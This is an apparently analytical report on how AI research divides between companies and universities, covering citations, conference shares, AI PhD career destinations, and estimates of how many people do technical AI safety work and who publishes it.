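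Citation rates vary widely between companies. Abdalla and colleagues found that the median paper from Meta had 8.0 citations per year since publication, compared with 4.5 for Google's parent company Alphabet, 2.8 for Microsoft and 1.6 for IBM. Stanford's median of 3.2 was higher than Microsoft's, and Carnegie Mellon's 2.1 was higher than IBM's. A few highly cited papers can also account for a high average. Company papers at the Brazilian conference averaged 30 citations and the others 7.5, but the median was four in both groups.

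By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021 and 19 of those of 2022, but the number had fallen to six by 2024. The six must exclude joint papers, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 publications and Microsoft to five. Some of the fall could therefore reflect more co-authorship with universities rather than less influence. The 2024 ranking will also change as citations accumulate.

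### Is company research narrower?

If companies worked on fewer subjects than universities, their extra citations could shift the whole field towards those subjects. Gnewuch and Ruas looked for a narrower focus by comparing what papers with different funding cite. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. The gap is small, and the ten fields appear to be the ones that company-funded papers cite most, which would produce some gap even if those papers were no more narrowly focused. The subjects cited differ somewhat more, with company-funded papers citing more linguistics and publicly funded papers citing more theoretical work.

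They also describe company-funded research as insular, because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. But publicly funded and unfunded papers favour their own kind even more strongly. The age of the literature cited hardly differs, averaging 4.8 years for company-funded papers and 5.0 for unfunded ones. These results support a modest difference in emphasis, but not the claim that companies mostly cite one another.

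A company may influence what professors and students study without appearing on any of their papers, and citations don't capture that influence. In Abdalla and colleagues' sample, 66% of professors whose funding history was online had received company money, and 74% of students with information online had held a company scholarship or internship.

### Why the conference share fell

Either companies are publishing less or universities are publishing more. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. NeurIPS alone published 2,334 papers in 2021, and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 5,290 for 2025.

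Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined, but their chart shows percentages. With growth on this scale, the number of industry papers would have fallen between 2021 and 2024 only if companies' share had dropped by more than 45%, for example from 40% to below 22%. If the share dropped by less than that, companies published more papers than before, but universities increased their output faster.

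Companies as a whole have kept publishing preprints, though a few laboratories may have stopped, but academic output has grown faster. Among the papers that Maganur and Kejriwal could classify, those with a company author tripled between 2021 and 2025, from 3,257 to 10,035, while purely academic papers grew three and a half times.

Companies may, however, be sending fewer of their papers to conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest this but don't test it. They note that Meta described LLaMA only in a preprint and that OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. If companies post preprints but skip conferences, industry's conference share falls and its preprint share does not, whereas if they publish nothing, both fall. Industry's conference share has declined while its preprint share has stayed level, which fits the first case better. But the preprint estimates could miss a change of several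 percentage points, and they begin only in 2021, when the conference share was already at or past its peak.

Faster academic growth is the best-supported explanation, and a move away from conferences may also have contributed. The evidence that companies hold back whole papers is weaker because it comes mainly from what they disclose about their models.

### What companies keep to themselves

Developers now disclose less about their models. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with open-source training code as without training code. By 2023, developers were withholding the code for most notable models, and the gap has widened since.

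The papers that companies submit to conferences are about as open as academic ones. Coakley and colleagues checked whether papers provided seven things that help others repeat the work, such as code, datasets and hardware details. They compared company and academic papers on each item, for each conference and year. Company papers did better in 200 of the 377 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that chance could explain. Company papers had been behind until 2017. The researchers suggest that companies may now submit mainly research that no longer gives them a competitive edge, some of it essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. If so, companies could be growing more secretive about the research closest to their products even while their conference papers are open.

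Sector shares are a poor way to detect such secrecy, because frontier companies write only a small part of all industry papers. If they had withheld 500 papers in 2025 that they would have posted a few years earlier, adding these back would raise companies' share of the classified preprints from 35.4% to 36.5%, a change well within the margin of error. The change would be just as small if the 500 included the year's most important capabilities research.

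## Where do new AI PhDs go to work?

Most new AI PhDs in North America go to work for companies, but the share fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. These figures come from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks computing departments in the United States and Canada each year where their new PhDs went. Stanford HAI publishes the results for graduates who specialised in AI.

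### From parity to three quarters

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 7 | 134 | 48% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 154 | 66% |
| 2013 | 74 | 51 | 7 | 132 | 56% |
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 2 | 178 | 65% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
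| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

As industry's share rose between 2010 and 2022, the number of new AI PhDs going to companies grew from 76 to 280, while the number going to universities grew from 72 to 79. Companies therefore absorbed nearly all the growth in AI PhDs. There were 80 more graduates in 2024 than in 2022, with universities taking 66 more, companies eight more and government six more. Industry's share fell back to its 2017 level, although companies hired two and a half times as many AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2017.

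The number of new AI PhDs going to industry stayed flat, but industry's share fell by twelve percentage points. Stanford HAI's summary incorrectly states that the share stayed flat. The number taking academic jobs nearly doubled, but academia's share rose only from 22% to 33%.

The same report also gives industry's share for 2024 as 62.75%, because it uses two denominators:

- 288 ÷ 442 = 65.2%, counting only graduates who went to companies, universities or government
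- 288 ÷ 459 = 62.75%, also counting about 17 who were self-employed, unemployed or in the survey's "other" category

Either figure is fine alone, but the 77% for 2022 uses the narrower denominator, so comparing it with 62.75% would exaggerate the fall by more than two percentage points.

### Companies regained most of the lost share in 2025

The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the 2025 survey report, covers the next year's graduates but gives destinations only for computing PhDs as a whole, not for AI separately. Among 63 departments that reported every year, 63.1% of the US graduates of 2022 with a known outcome went into industry. That share dropped to 60.0% the next year and 54.8% the year after, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

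These departments awarded 16% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024. If the number of graduates with known jobs grew at the same rate, companies hired about 30% more graduates than the year before, and universities hired about 4% fewer.

AI graduates probably moved back towards companies in 2025, as computing PhDs did overall. They made up 28% of computing PhDs in an earlier Taulbee Survey, according to Inside Higher Ed. If their destinations had not changed, industry's share of other computing PhDs would have had to rise by about nine points to produce the overall increase, which is possible but seems less likely. The 2022–2024 reversal now looks more like a dip than the start of a long decline.

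### How reliable the survey is

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports replies from 157 of 314 departments in 2024 and 141 of 226 in 2025. The response rate rose from 50% to 62% only because the association invited fewer departments. The AI figures appear to be totals for whichever departments replied each year, so a change in who replied could look like a change in where graduates went. Such a change probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the fixed group of 63 departments also shows a fall.

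In 2025, departments also didn't know what had become of 578 of 2,093 US graduates. Industry's share of the known outcomes was 61.7%, but its share of all graduates could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the missing people joined companies, to 72%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing graduates could easily account for a shift of a few points from one year to the next. There are also so few AI graduates that if a dozen had chosen differently in 2024, industry's share of them would have moved by nearly three points.

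It is also unclear who counts as an AI PhD. *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status*, from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, lists 205 US doctorates in artificial intelligence for 2022, compared with 362 in the Taulbee figures. NCSES classifies each doctorate under a single field, so some people who worked on AI probably appear under computer science.

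NCSES also runs an annual census of new US doctorates, a useful check on the Taulbee Survey. The census's response rate has consistently exceeded 90%, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The numbers below are calculated from the percentages in NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* for 2024 and the matching tables for 2022 and 2023, then rounded to the nearest ten. A postdoc is a temporary research post after the PhD.

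| Plans of new computing PhDs | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in industry | 880 | 880 | 800 |
| Academic job other than a postdoc | 260 | 280 | 390 |
| Postdoc | 320 | 330 | 440 |
| Still seeking work or further study | 370 | 410 | 500 |

Industry's share of everyone with a definite job or postdoc barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then fell from 55% to 47% in 2024. Two surveys with different methods therefore show the reversal, though the Taulbee figures already show a fall in 2023.

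### Why universities took more graduates

Universities offered more postdocs, which account for nearly half of the growth in new AI PhDs going into academia between 2022 and 2024. New tenure-track professorships, which can become permanent, account for a little under a third. Postdoc numbers were also rising across science generally. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026) counts 69,877 postdocs in all fields in 2024, a record, after a decline from 2020 to 2022.

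Both surveys record only what people do straight after the PhD, and many postdocs don't stay in academia. The departments that answered the Taulbee Survey filled 303 assistant professorships in 2025, and about 38% of those with a known source went to recent postdocs. Adjusting for the departments that didn't answer gives roughly 180 such hires a year, while about 320 computing graduates took postdocs in 2022 and 440 did in 2024. Some former postdocs find academic posts abroad or in other departments, but others will join companies. Part of the reversal may therefore be due to graduates reaching industry a few years later.

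Weaker hiring by companies is the other likely cause. R&D World cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire that new-graduate hiring at major technology companies had fallen to half its pre-pandemic level. That figure covers graduates in general, and hiring of AI PhDs could have held up better. Companies hired slightly more AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, while their hiring of computing PhDs overall fell by about 9%. But the number of computing PhDs still looking for work or further study rose by about a third over the same two years, which a growing preference for universities would not obviously explain.

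Visas could also push people towards academia. Universities can sponsor skilled workers outside the annual cap that limits companies, so a foreign graduate who can't get a visa through a company may take an academic post instead. If this were the main cause, US citizens and permanent residents should have been largely unaffected. The 2023 figures in NCSES's *S&E doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* (2026) and the 2024 figures in NCSES's *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* show otherwise:

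| Computing PhDs who were US citizens or permanent residents, with plans in the US | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 277 | 260 |
| Academic job other than a postdoc | 121 | 154 |
| Postdoc | 93 | 147 |
| Other | 68 | 61 |
| Industry's share | 50% | 42% |

Industry's share fell by about eight points in this group, about the same as among all computing graduates. Visas may still have had some effect. Across all of science and engineering, the number of temporary visa holders with a US industry job fell 25%, from 4,598 in 2023 to 3,459 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Temporary visa holder research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. The number fell 20% among citizens and permanent residents. The difference could matter more in AI, where temporary visa holders earned 141 of the 205 doctorates that NCSES counted in 2022. Even so, the large fall among citizens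 and permanent residents points to a general weakness in company hiring.

It is harder to test whether companies have come to prefer people without PhDs, because both surveys cover only people with PhDs. If companies do prefer them, the number of PhDs hired should fall and stay low, or PhDs should at least hold a smaller share of research jobs. The recovery in 2025 is evidence against a lasting fall in the number hired, but only the companies' own hiring records could show whether the share has fallen.

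On this evidence, companies hired fewer computing PhDs while universities had more jobs to offer, and both conditions had eased by 2025. In the departments that reported every year, the number of assistant professors rose from 2020 to a peak in 2024, then fell by 6.6% in 2025, when academia's share of new PhDs also dropped back. New enrolments in computer science doctoral programmes fell by 15% in 2025, which the Computing Research Association expects to reduce the number of PhDs in the early 2030s.

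### Professors who leave and researchers who return

One unusual year of graduates changes the overall mix of researchers very little. Of the AI PhDs who graduated from 2010 to 2023 and whose sector is known, 67.0% started in industry. Including the 2024 graduates lowers that to 66.7%. If nobody had changed sector after their first job, industry's share of recent PhDs would have stopped growing in 2024 but barely fallen.

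Stanford HAI argues that the reversal challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, but much of that worry is about established professors, and graduates' first jobs reveal little about them. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, computing departments reported losing 267 faculty members in 2025. Of these, 105 retired, 101 moved to another academic post and only 20 took a job outside academia, not necessarily in a company. The same survey lists about 3,600 tenure-track professors, so those 20 departures equal roughly 0.6% of that number.

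AI professors probably leave at a higher rate, since companies want them most. But even if they were a quarter of all computing professors and accounted for all 20 departures, only about 2% of them would leave each year. That isn't an exodus, though it could add up over a decade, and losing a few leading professors can have an outsized effect.

More people moved in the other direction. Departments hired 55 people from industry in 2025, 13% of all hires with a known source. The association says most of them took teaching and other posts off the tenure track, but its own breakdown suggests otherwise. About 89% of the new assistant professors were new PhDs or came from postdocs or other universities, so the remaining 25 or so must have come from industry. It is unclear from the figures how many of the 55 had worked in research, or on AI.

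Competition from companies may also stop people from becoming professors. Departments failed to fill 22% of the assistant professorships they advertised in 2025. The reason they gave most often for unfilled posts of any rank was that candidates had turned down their offers. Those candidates may have gone to companies, where pay is often much higher, but many probably accepted offers from other universities, since 101 professors moved between universities that year.

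The largest gap in the evidence concerns professors who work in both sectors at once. The survey's categories of loss don't include joining a company while keeping a university post. Eleven of the 267 switched to part-time work, but the survey doesn't record what they did with the rest of their time, and a professor on leave at a company may not count as a loss at all. Many of the leading NeurIPS authors that Praas and colleagues studied hold joint posts, so counting departures could miss much of the movement into companies.

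## How many people do alignment research, and how many work inside AI companies?

By the most detailed public count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and 90 of them (15%) worked for frontier AI companies. The companies' real share is probably higher, perhaps a quarter, but they have disclosed so little about their teams that it could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%.

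Nobody has published a comparable count of alignment researchers alone, so technical AI safety, the wider category, has to stand in for it.

### How McAleese made the count

The figure of 600 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong. In 2022, McAleese had estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety. The 2025 post initially listed 620 FTEs at 68 active organisations, but a reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice. Removing the duplicate left 604 FTEs at 67 organisations.

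McAleese searched the web for organisations and made "an intuitive guess" at the number for each one from its team page, LinkedIn presence and research output. This works tolerably for a nonprofit with a dozen people on its website, but much less well for a company with thousands of employees and no public list of its safety staff. For those companies, McAleese guessed how many full-time people were behind the published research agendas and papers, so the number will be too low for a company that leaves much of its safety work unpublished.

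The two counts aren't fully comparable either. The 2022 figure included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and academics, whom McAleese found mainly by looking up authors on a forum for alignment research. The 2025 list has no such group, although it includes two individuals. Other estimates for 2022 ranged from about 100 to 300, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500 for everyone working to reduce existential risk from AI. It is plausible that the field roughly doubled in three years, but both counts are uncertain.

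An exponential curve fitted to McAleese's data grows by 21% a year. At that rate, the field would reach about 770 FTEs by December 2026.

### The 2025 count by sector

McAleese grouped the organisations by research topic, so the breakdown below regroups them by sector. It has 66 active organisations, one fewer than McAleese states, but the same total of 604 FTEs.

| Sector | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs | Largest entries |
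|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 4 | 90 | 14.9% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
| Safety start-ups and other companies | 11 | 73 | 12.1% | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
| Universities | 17 | 136 | 22.5% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Nonprofits, training programmes and independent researchers | 32 | 254 | 42.1% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
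| Government | 2 | 51 | 8.4% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

Measured against the uncorrected total of 620, the frontier companies' share is 14.5%.

Nonprofits employ about two fifths of the people on McAleese's list, more than any other group, but they produced under 5% of AI publications in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. Universities, which write most AI papers, employ less than a quarter of the people on the list.

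Companies of all kinds employ 27% of the people on the list. That is close to the share of authors at a 2022 language-processing conference who worked in industry, which Abdalla and colleagues put at 30%. The mix of companies is different, though, because nearly half of the safety researchers at companies work for start-ups and other small firms. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has almost as many people on the list as Google DeepMind.

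Some organisations are hard to classify. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, is counted here as a nonprofit with 19 people. If testing fees from AI companies made it a business under the OECD's definition, the share of start-ups and other companies would rise from 12.1% to 15.2%, and the frontier companies' share would stay the same.

Leaving out the organisations that McAleese classed under evaluations, AI security or forecasting comes somewhat closer to measuring alignment research proper. This removes 126 FTEs, including all of the UK institute's, and raises the frontier companies' share to 19% of the remaining 478. A finer breakdown isn't possible because the data list only one topic per organisation. All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, for example, although the company also has an alignment science team.

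### Who is missing from the list

McAleese counted people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The most basic objection, from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is that this leaves out many academics who do safety research without using the label. The researcher also put the centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while McAleese's list has 10. McAleese accepted the general point and gave the example of a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and who is not included in the count.

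The only Chinese entry on the technical list is a 10-person group at Peking University. Including Chinese universities and state institutes would lower the share of the four frontier companies, while including Chinese AI companies would raise the share of companies as a whole.

Another reader tried to estimate how many people the list misses. In 2022 McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but the 2025 data imply more than 100. If each new version finds people who had already been in the field for years, the 2025 figure might need to rise by 50–100%. That increase is probably too large because, as McAleese replied, part of the revision comes from a change in the model, which now assumes that every organisation has always had its present size.

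The counts also include some employees of safety organisations who don't do research. This matters most for nonprofits and training programmes, where some staff organise programmes and manage other people's projects.

The company figures look too low. On the list, OpenAI has as many safety researchers as Transluce, a nonprofit founded in 2024, and half as many as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Readers were also surprised by the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one thought the Google DeepMind team had more than 40 people. McAleese agreed that the figures for these fast-growing companies could be underestimates, and that many more employees might work on safety some of the time.

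### What the companies have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety twice a year, has repeatedly asked the companies how many people they have working on safety. In a July 2025 questionnaire, it asked each company to list its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It also asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), from more fundamental research.

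In later rounds, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported 20–30 people in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, and "10+" in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams in both rounds but gave no number, and Meta did the same in July. Google DeepMind gave no number in either round.

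The lists of teams still give some indication of headcount. In July 2026 OpenAI named eight safety sub-teams and projects, including interpretability, alignment evaluations, dangerous-capability evaluations and the automation of alignment research. With only 15 safety researchers, it would have about two for each. Anthropic named four areas (alignment science, interpretability, a red team that probes frontier models for dangerous abilities, and safeguards) and said there were more. Forty people could cover those, but only just.

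Outside the survey, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote in August 2024, in reply to a question on the Alignment Forum, that anything between 30 and 50 people was a defensible size for the alignment and frontier safety teams, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded people working on present-day safety or on robustness to adversarial attacks. McAleese's figure of 30, published a year later, is at the bottom of the range, which was already out of date by then.

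The highest estimate comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson described the numbers as rough. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Arb Research similarly found that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies.

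About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind must have had about 170 between them. McAleese's figure for those two is 70. The gap is far wider for OpenAI, where Olson's figure is 13 times McAleese's. Some of the difference must come from definitions. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, adversarial testing, policy work and protecting users from harmful content are different jobs. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs many people to protect them from harmful content.

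### How large could the companies' share be?

Suppose first that McAleese correctly counted 514 FTEs outside the four frontier companies. If the companies' teams were three times as large as listed, they would have 270 FTEs, or 270 ÷ (514 + 270) = 34% of the total. If the teams were five times as large, their share would be 47%.

But the list misses people outside the companies too. The table below varies both numbers, using the suggested undercount of 50–100% for everyone else.

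| Frontier company teams | Everyone else as counted (514) | Everyone else 50% higher (771) | Everyone else doubled (1,028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted (90) | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Three times as large (270) | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| Five times as large (450) | 47% | 37% | 30% |

The company statements and outside estimates support some cells better than others. Raising Google DeepMind's count to 40 and leaving all other counts unchanged gives 100 people at companies, a share of 16%. At the high end, adding McAleese's five people at Meta to Olson's 373 gives 378, a share of 42%. Five times McAleese's figure would be more people than even Olson found.

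Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be the best guide to the middle of this range, because the two estimates for them are less odd than the two for OpenAI. Olson's figure for the pair is about 2.4 times McAleese's. If the same ratio held for all four companies, they would have about 220 people. Their share would then be 30% if the count of everyone else is right, or 22% if the list misses a third of the people outside the companies. A quarter is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence is too thin to rule out a share ten points higher or lower.

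If 220 people worked at frontier companies and the other counts stayed the same, industry would have 40% of the field, including the 73 people at start-ups and other companies.

*Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview, cites a much larger estimate from 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including researchers at the big companies and in academia. That estimate covers more than technical research. McAleese counted another 500 or so people working on policy, governance and advocacy, only 20 of them at AI companies. Dividing 90 or even 378 company researchers by several thousand would be a mistake, because the larger total includes kinds of people that neither company figure was meant to cover.

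### Safety work inside product teams

These estimates mainly count people on teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their job description. Other teams do much of the work that makes a company's models behave as intended, especially in post-training, when developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

Z.ai's two survey answers show how much a headcount can depend on which teams are included. In December 2025 it counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together and reported 20–30 people. In July 2026 it listed only a "Safety Center", which works on jailbreak prevention and safety filters, and reported more than 10. Z.ai may also have reorganised or lost staff, but the change in which teams it counted could explain the whole drop. Its December figure is higher than McAleese's figure for safety researchers at OpenAI.

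At Google DeepMind, the boundary between the AGI safety team and other teams has become less clear. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the safety team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's main family of models, because it thought they took a lot of effort and were poor analogies for future risks. The team now works closely with the Gemini teams to get alignment methods into production, because it expects today's models to resemble the ones that will speed up AI research. It has also built monitoring systems for AI agents with Google's security teams. In 2024 the safety team did much of the work on the company's framework for severe risks itself, but by 2026 many teams across Google were involved.

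A headcount of the original team would miss most of this expansion, but including everyone on the other teams would overstate it. Many of them presumably spend only part of their time on safety, and outsiders can't see how much.

The effect could be large even if each person contributes little. If 5% of the 11,000 people in Olson's count, or 550 employees, spent one day a week on safety research without belonging to a safety team, they would add 110 FTEs. That is more than McAleese's total for all four frontier companies, and it would raise the companies' share from 15% to 28%.

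The same rule should apply to universities. If a thousand academics outside the listed groups spent a tenth of their time on alignment, they would add 100 FTEs and bring the companies' share back down to about 25%. A thousand is a small number for a field in which academics wrote or co-wrote more than 25,000 preprints in 2025.

Including product safety in the narrower sense has a more one-sided effect. The more of this work a count includes, the more industrial the field will look, regardless of any change in alignment research itself. The directory entry *Google Deepmind* lists a mitigations team alongside teams for interpretability and for supervising models more capable than their overseers. The mitigations team's work includes refusal training as well as account bans, which only organisations with a product can issue.

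Reorganisations cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, and a spokesperson said its six or seven members had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company, according to the news report *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. A count based on team names would record a loss of six or seven people, though perhaps none of them had stopped doing the work.

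### Growth inside and outside companies

McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year can't show whether the companies' share has risen or fallen, because McAleese assumes that each organisation has always had its 2025 size. This assumption puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind started. All the growth in the estimate comes from new organisations, and of the four frontier companies, only Meta has a safety group with a founding date after 2022.

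When the spreadsheet is broken down by sector, this assumption produces a spurious decline in the frontier companies' share of safety research, because it rules out any growth inside a company. The 2025 data imply 386 FTEs in 2022, of whom 85 (22%) worked at frontier companies. By 2025 the companies gain only Meta's five people, while the number of FTEs elsewhere rises from 301 to 514, so the companies' share drops to 15%.

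However, organisations founded since 2023 had 243 FTEs in 2025, or 40% of the field. Nonprofits had 126 of these, start-ups 53 and government 51. Some of these people moved from older organisations, including three institutes that closed or ended their technical work in 2024, so not all 243 are additions to the field. Still, the frontier companies would have needed to grow rapidly to keep their share.

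Google DeepMind's safety team reported that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first seven or eight months of 2024, a total of 90% in about 20 months. A field growing by 21% a year would have grown by about 36% over the same period.

The figures for OpenAI are much less orderly. In 2022 McAleese estimated that it had about 10 safety researchers. The next year Jan Leike, a leader of its Superalignment team, said that the team alone had about 20 people. By one count the company had around 30 safety researchers in 2024 and lost 14 of them that year, which would fit with McAleese's figure of 15 for 2025. Olson's figure of 200 is from early 2026. These figures cover different groups of people, so they can't be read as a single trend, but they suggest that company teams can shrink quickly as well as grow.

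McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had about 10 people each in 2022 and 45 together in 2025. Their combined number grew by a factor of 2.25, while the estimated total doubled. The estimates are too rough for this difference to mean much.

This evidence suggests that safety teams at frontier companies have grown at least as fast as the rest of the field. The companies mostly enlarged existing teams, while growth elsewhere came largely from new organisations. The argument that companies' share has risen depends heavily on Google DeepMind, because Anthropic, which probably has one of the largest safety staffs, has not published the headcounts for two different dates that are needed to measure its growth.

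Even a fast-growing safety team can become a smaller part of its company if the company grows faster. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, an average of 78% a year. That is well above the growth Google DeepMind reported for its safety team.

In a 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind described a shortage of people as by far its safety team's biggest constraint. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised roles in every area of the team's research.

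## Who publishes alignment research?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the organisations best known for safety research, together appear on at most about a tenth of the technical AI safety papers that three leading machine learning conferences have accepted since 2019. But other researchers cite these companies' work far more often than work from leading universities, and the companies publish much of their safety research outside conferences. This section again uses technical AI safety as a proxy for alignment, because none of the counts by organisation separates the two.

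### Safety papers at three conferences

The conference figures come from the LessWrong survey of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The survey's results are also available in a searchable online tracker. A language model used the titles and abstracts of 55,794 accepted papers to sort them into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It also scored how central safety was to each safety paper.

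| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, while the total number of accepted papers grew about fourfold. The sharpest rise came in 2024, when the conferences accepted a third more papers than the year before but 3.7 times as many on safety. Chatbots probably contributed a lot to that rise, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and research prompted by it would have started to reach conferences in large numbers about a year later.

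The boundary between the classes is fuzzy, since a paper on why models make things up could count as safety or as truthfulness. In an independent count, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found 2,874 papers purely about safety, or 2.8%, which is close to the LessWrong survey's 3.2% for the same years. The number of papers depends much more on where one looks and what one includes. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a group at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition and counts about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023.

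### Which organisations appear on the papers

For the second part of the survey, the researchers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each name as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and chose the organisation that had led the work.

MATS led 48 papers, followed by the Quebec AI institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every paper with at least one affiliated author is counted, Google DeepMind has 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

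The ranking by lead organisation partly reflects how the lead was assigned. A training programme can count as the lead because of an acknowledgement alone, and the model sometimes assigned the lead to Mila for papers that Mila members had only co-written or mentored.

Google DeepMind led about two fifths of the papers on which it appears, and its researchers were co-authors or mentors on the rest. Company researchers often write papers with academics in AI research generally. About three quarters of the 2025 preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal classified as having a company author also had an academic one.

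The three companies' counts add up to 232 (107 + 74 + 51), or about 10% of the papers searched. This is a maximum, because a paper with authors at two of the companies counts twice. If every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a Google DeepMind author, the share would be under 5%, but competitors probably don't write together that often. The researchers estimate that their search missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the maximum to about 11%.

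That share is well below the quarter or so of safety researchers who probably work at frontier companies, partly because the conference papers include many by academics whom the headcounts leave out.

### Newcomers write most of the papers

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the survey's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the researchers could retrieve had one, or 16%. Nine papers are too few to establish a trend, but the share for 2019–2025 as a whole was also higher than in 2026. It must have been about a third, because about 600 papers had such a link from 2019 to 2026.

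Papers linked to the listed organisations and funders increased thirtyfold between 2019 and 2026, while papers without such a link increased from four to 804. Some of the latter may come from new organisations that aren't on the list, but most are probably by machine learning researchers who took up a safety topic. Roytburg and Miller classed 9,634 authors as purely safety researchers, and only 1,233 of them had more than one paper in the dataset. McAleese, by comparison, lists about 600 full-time equivalents. Most people who publish a safety paper at a conference probably work mainly on something else.

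The list includes the frontier companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so they can have appeared on at most 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 (16%), apart from any the search missed. Their actual number must be lower because the 150 include papers linked only to nonprofits or funders.

Among philanthropic funders, authors thanked Open Philanthropy most often, in 120 papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. That is more safety papers than Google DeepMind has helped to write. The acknowledgement counts are minimums because the search covered only the first part of the acknowledgements. They also don't show which sector did the work, because a foundation can pay for research at a university or a nonprofit.

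### What a fair comparison with the baseline would need

About 36% of AI preprints in 2025 had at least one company author, but that figure covers every company, so it isn't directly comparable to the 10% for these three. Many other companies do safety research in some sense. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon are among the ten companies with the most articles in ETO's *AI safety*, which uses the same very broad definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

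Industry's share of alignment research would match the baseline only if other companies appeared on about another quarter of the safety papers, and nobody has checked whether they do.

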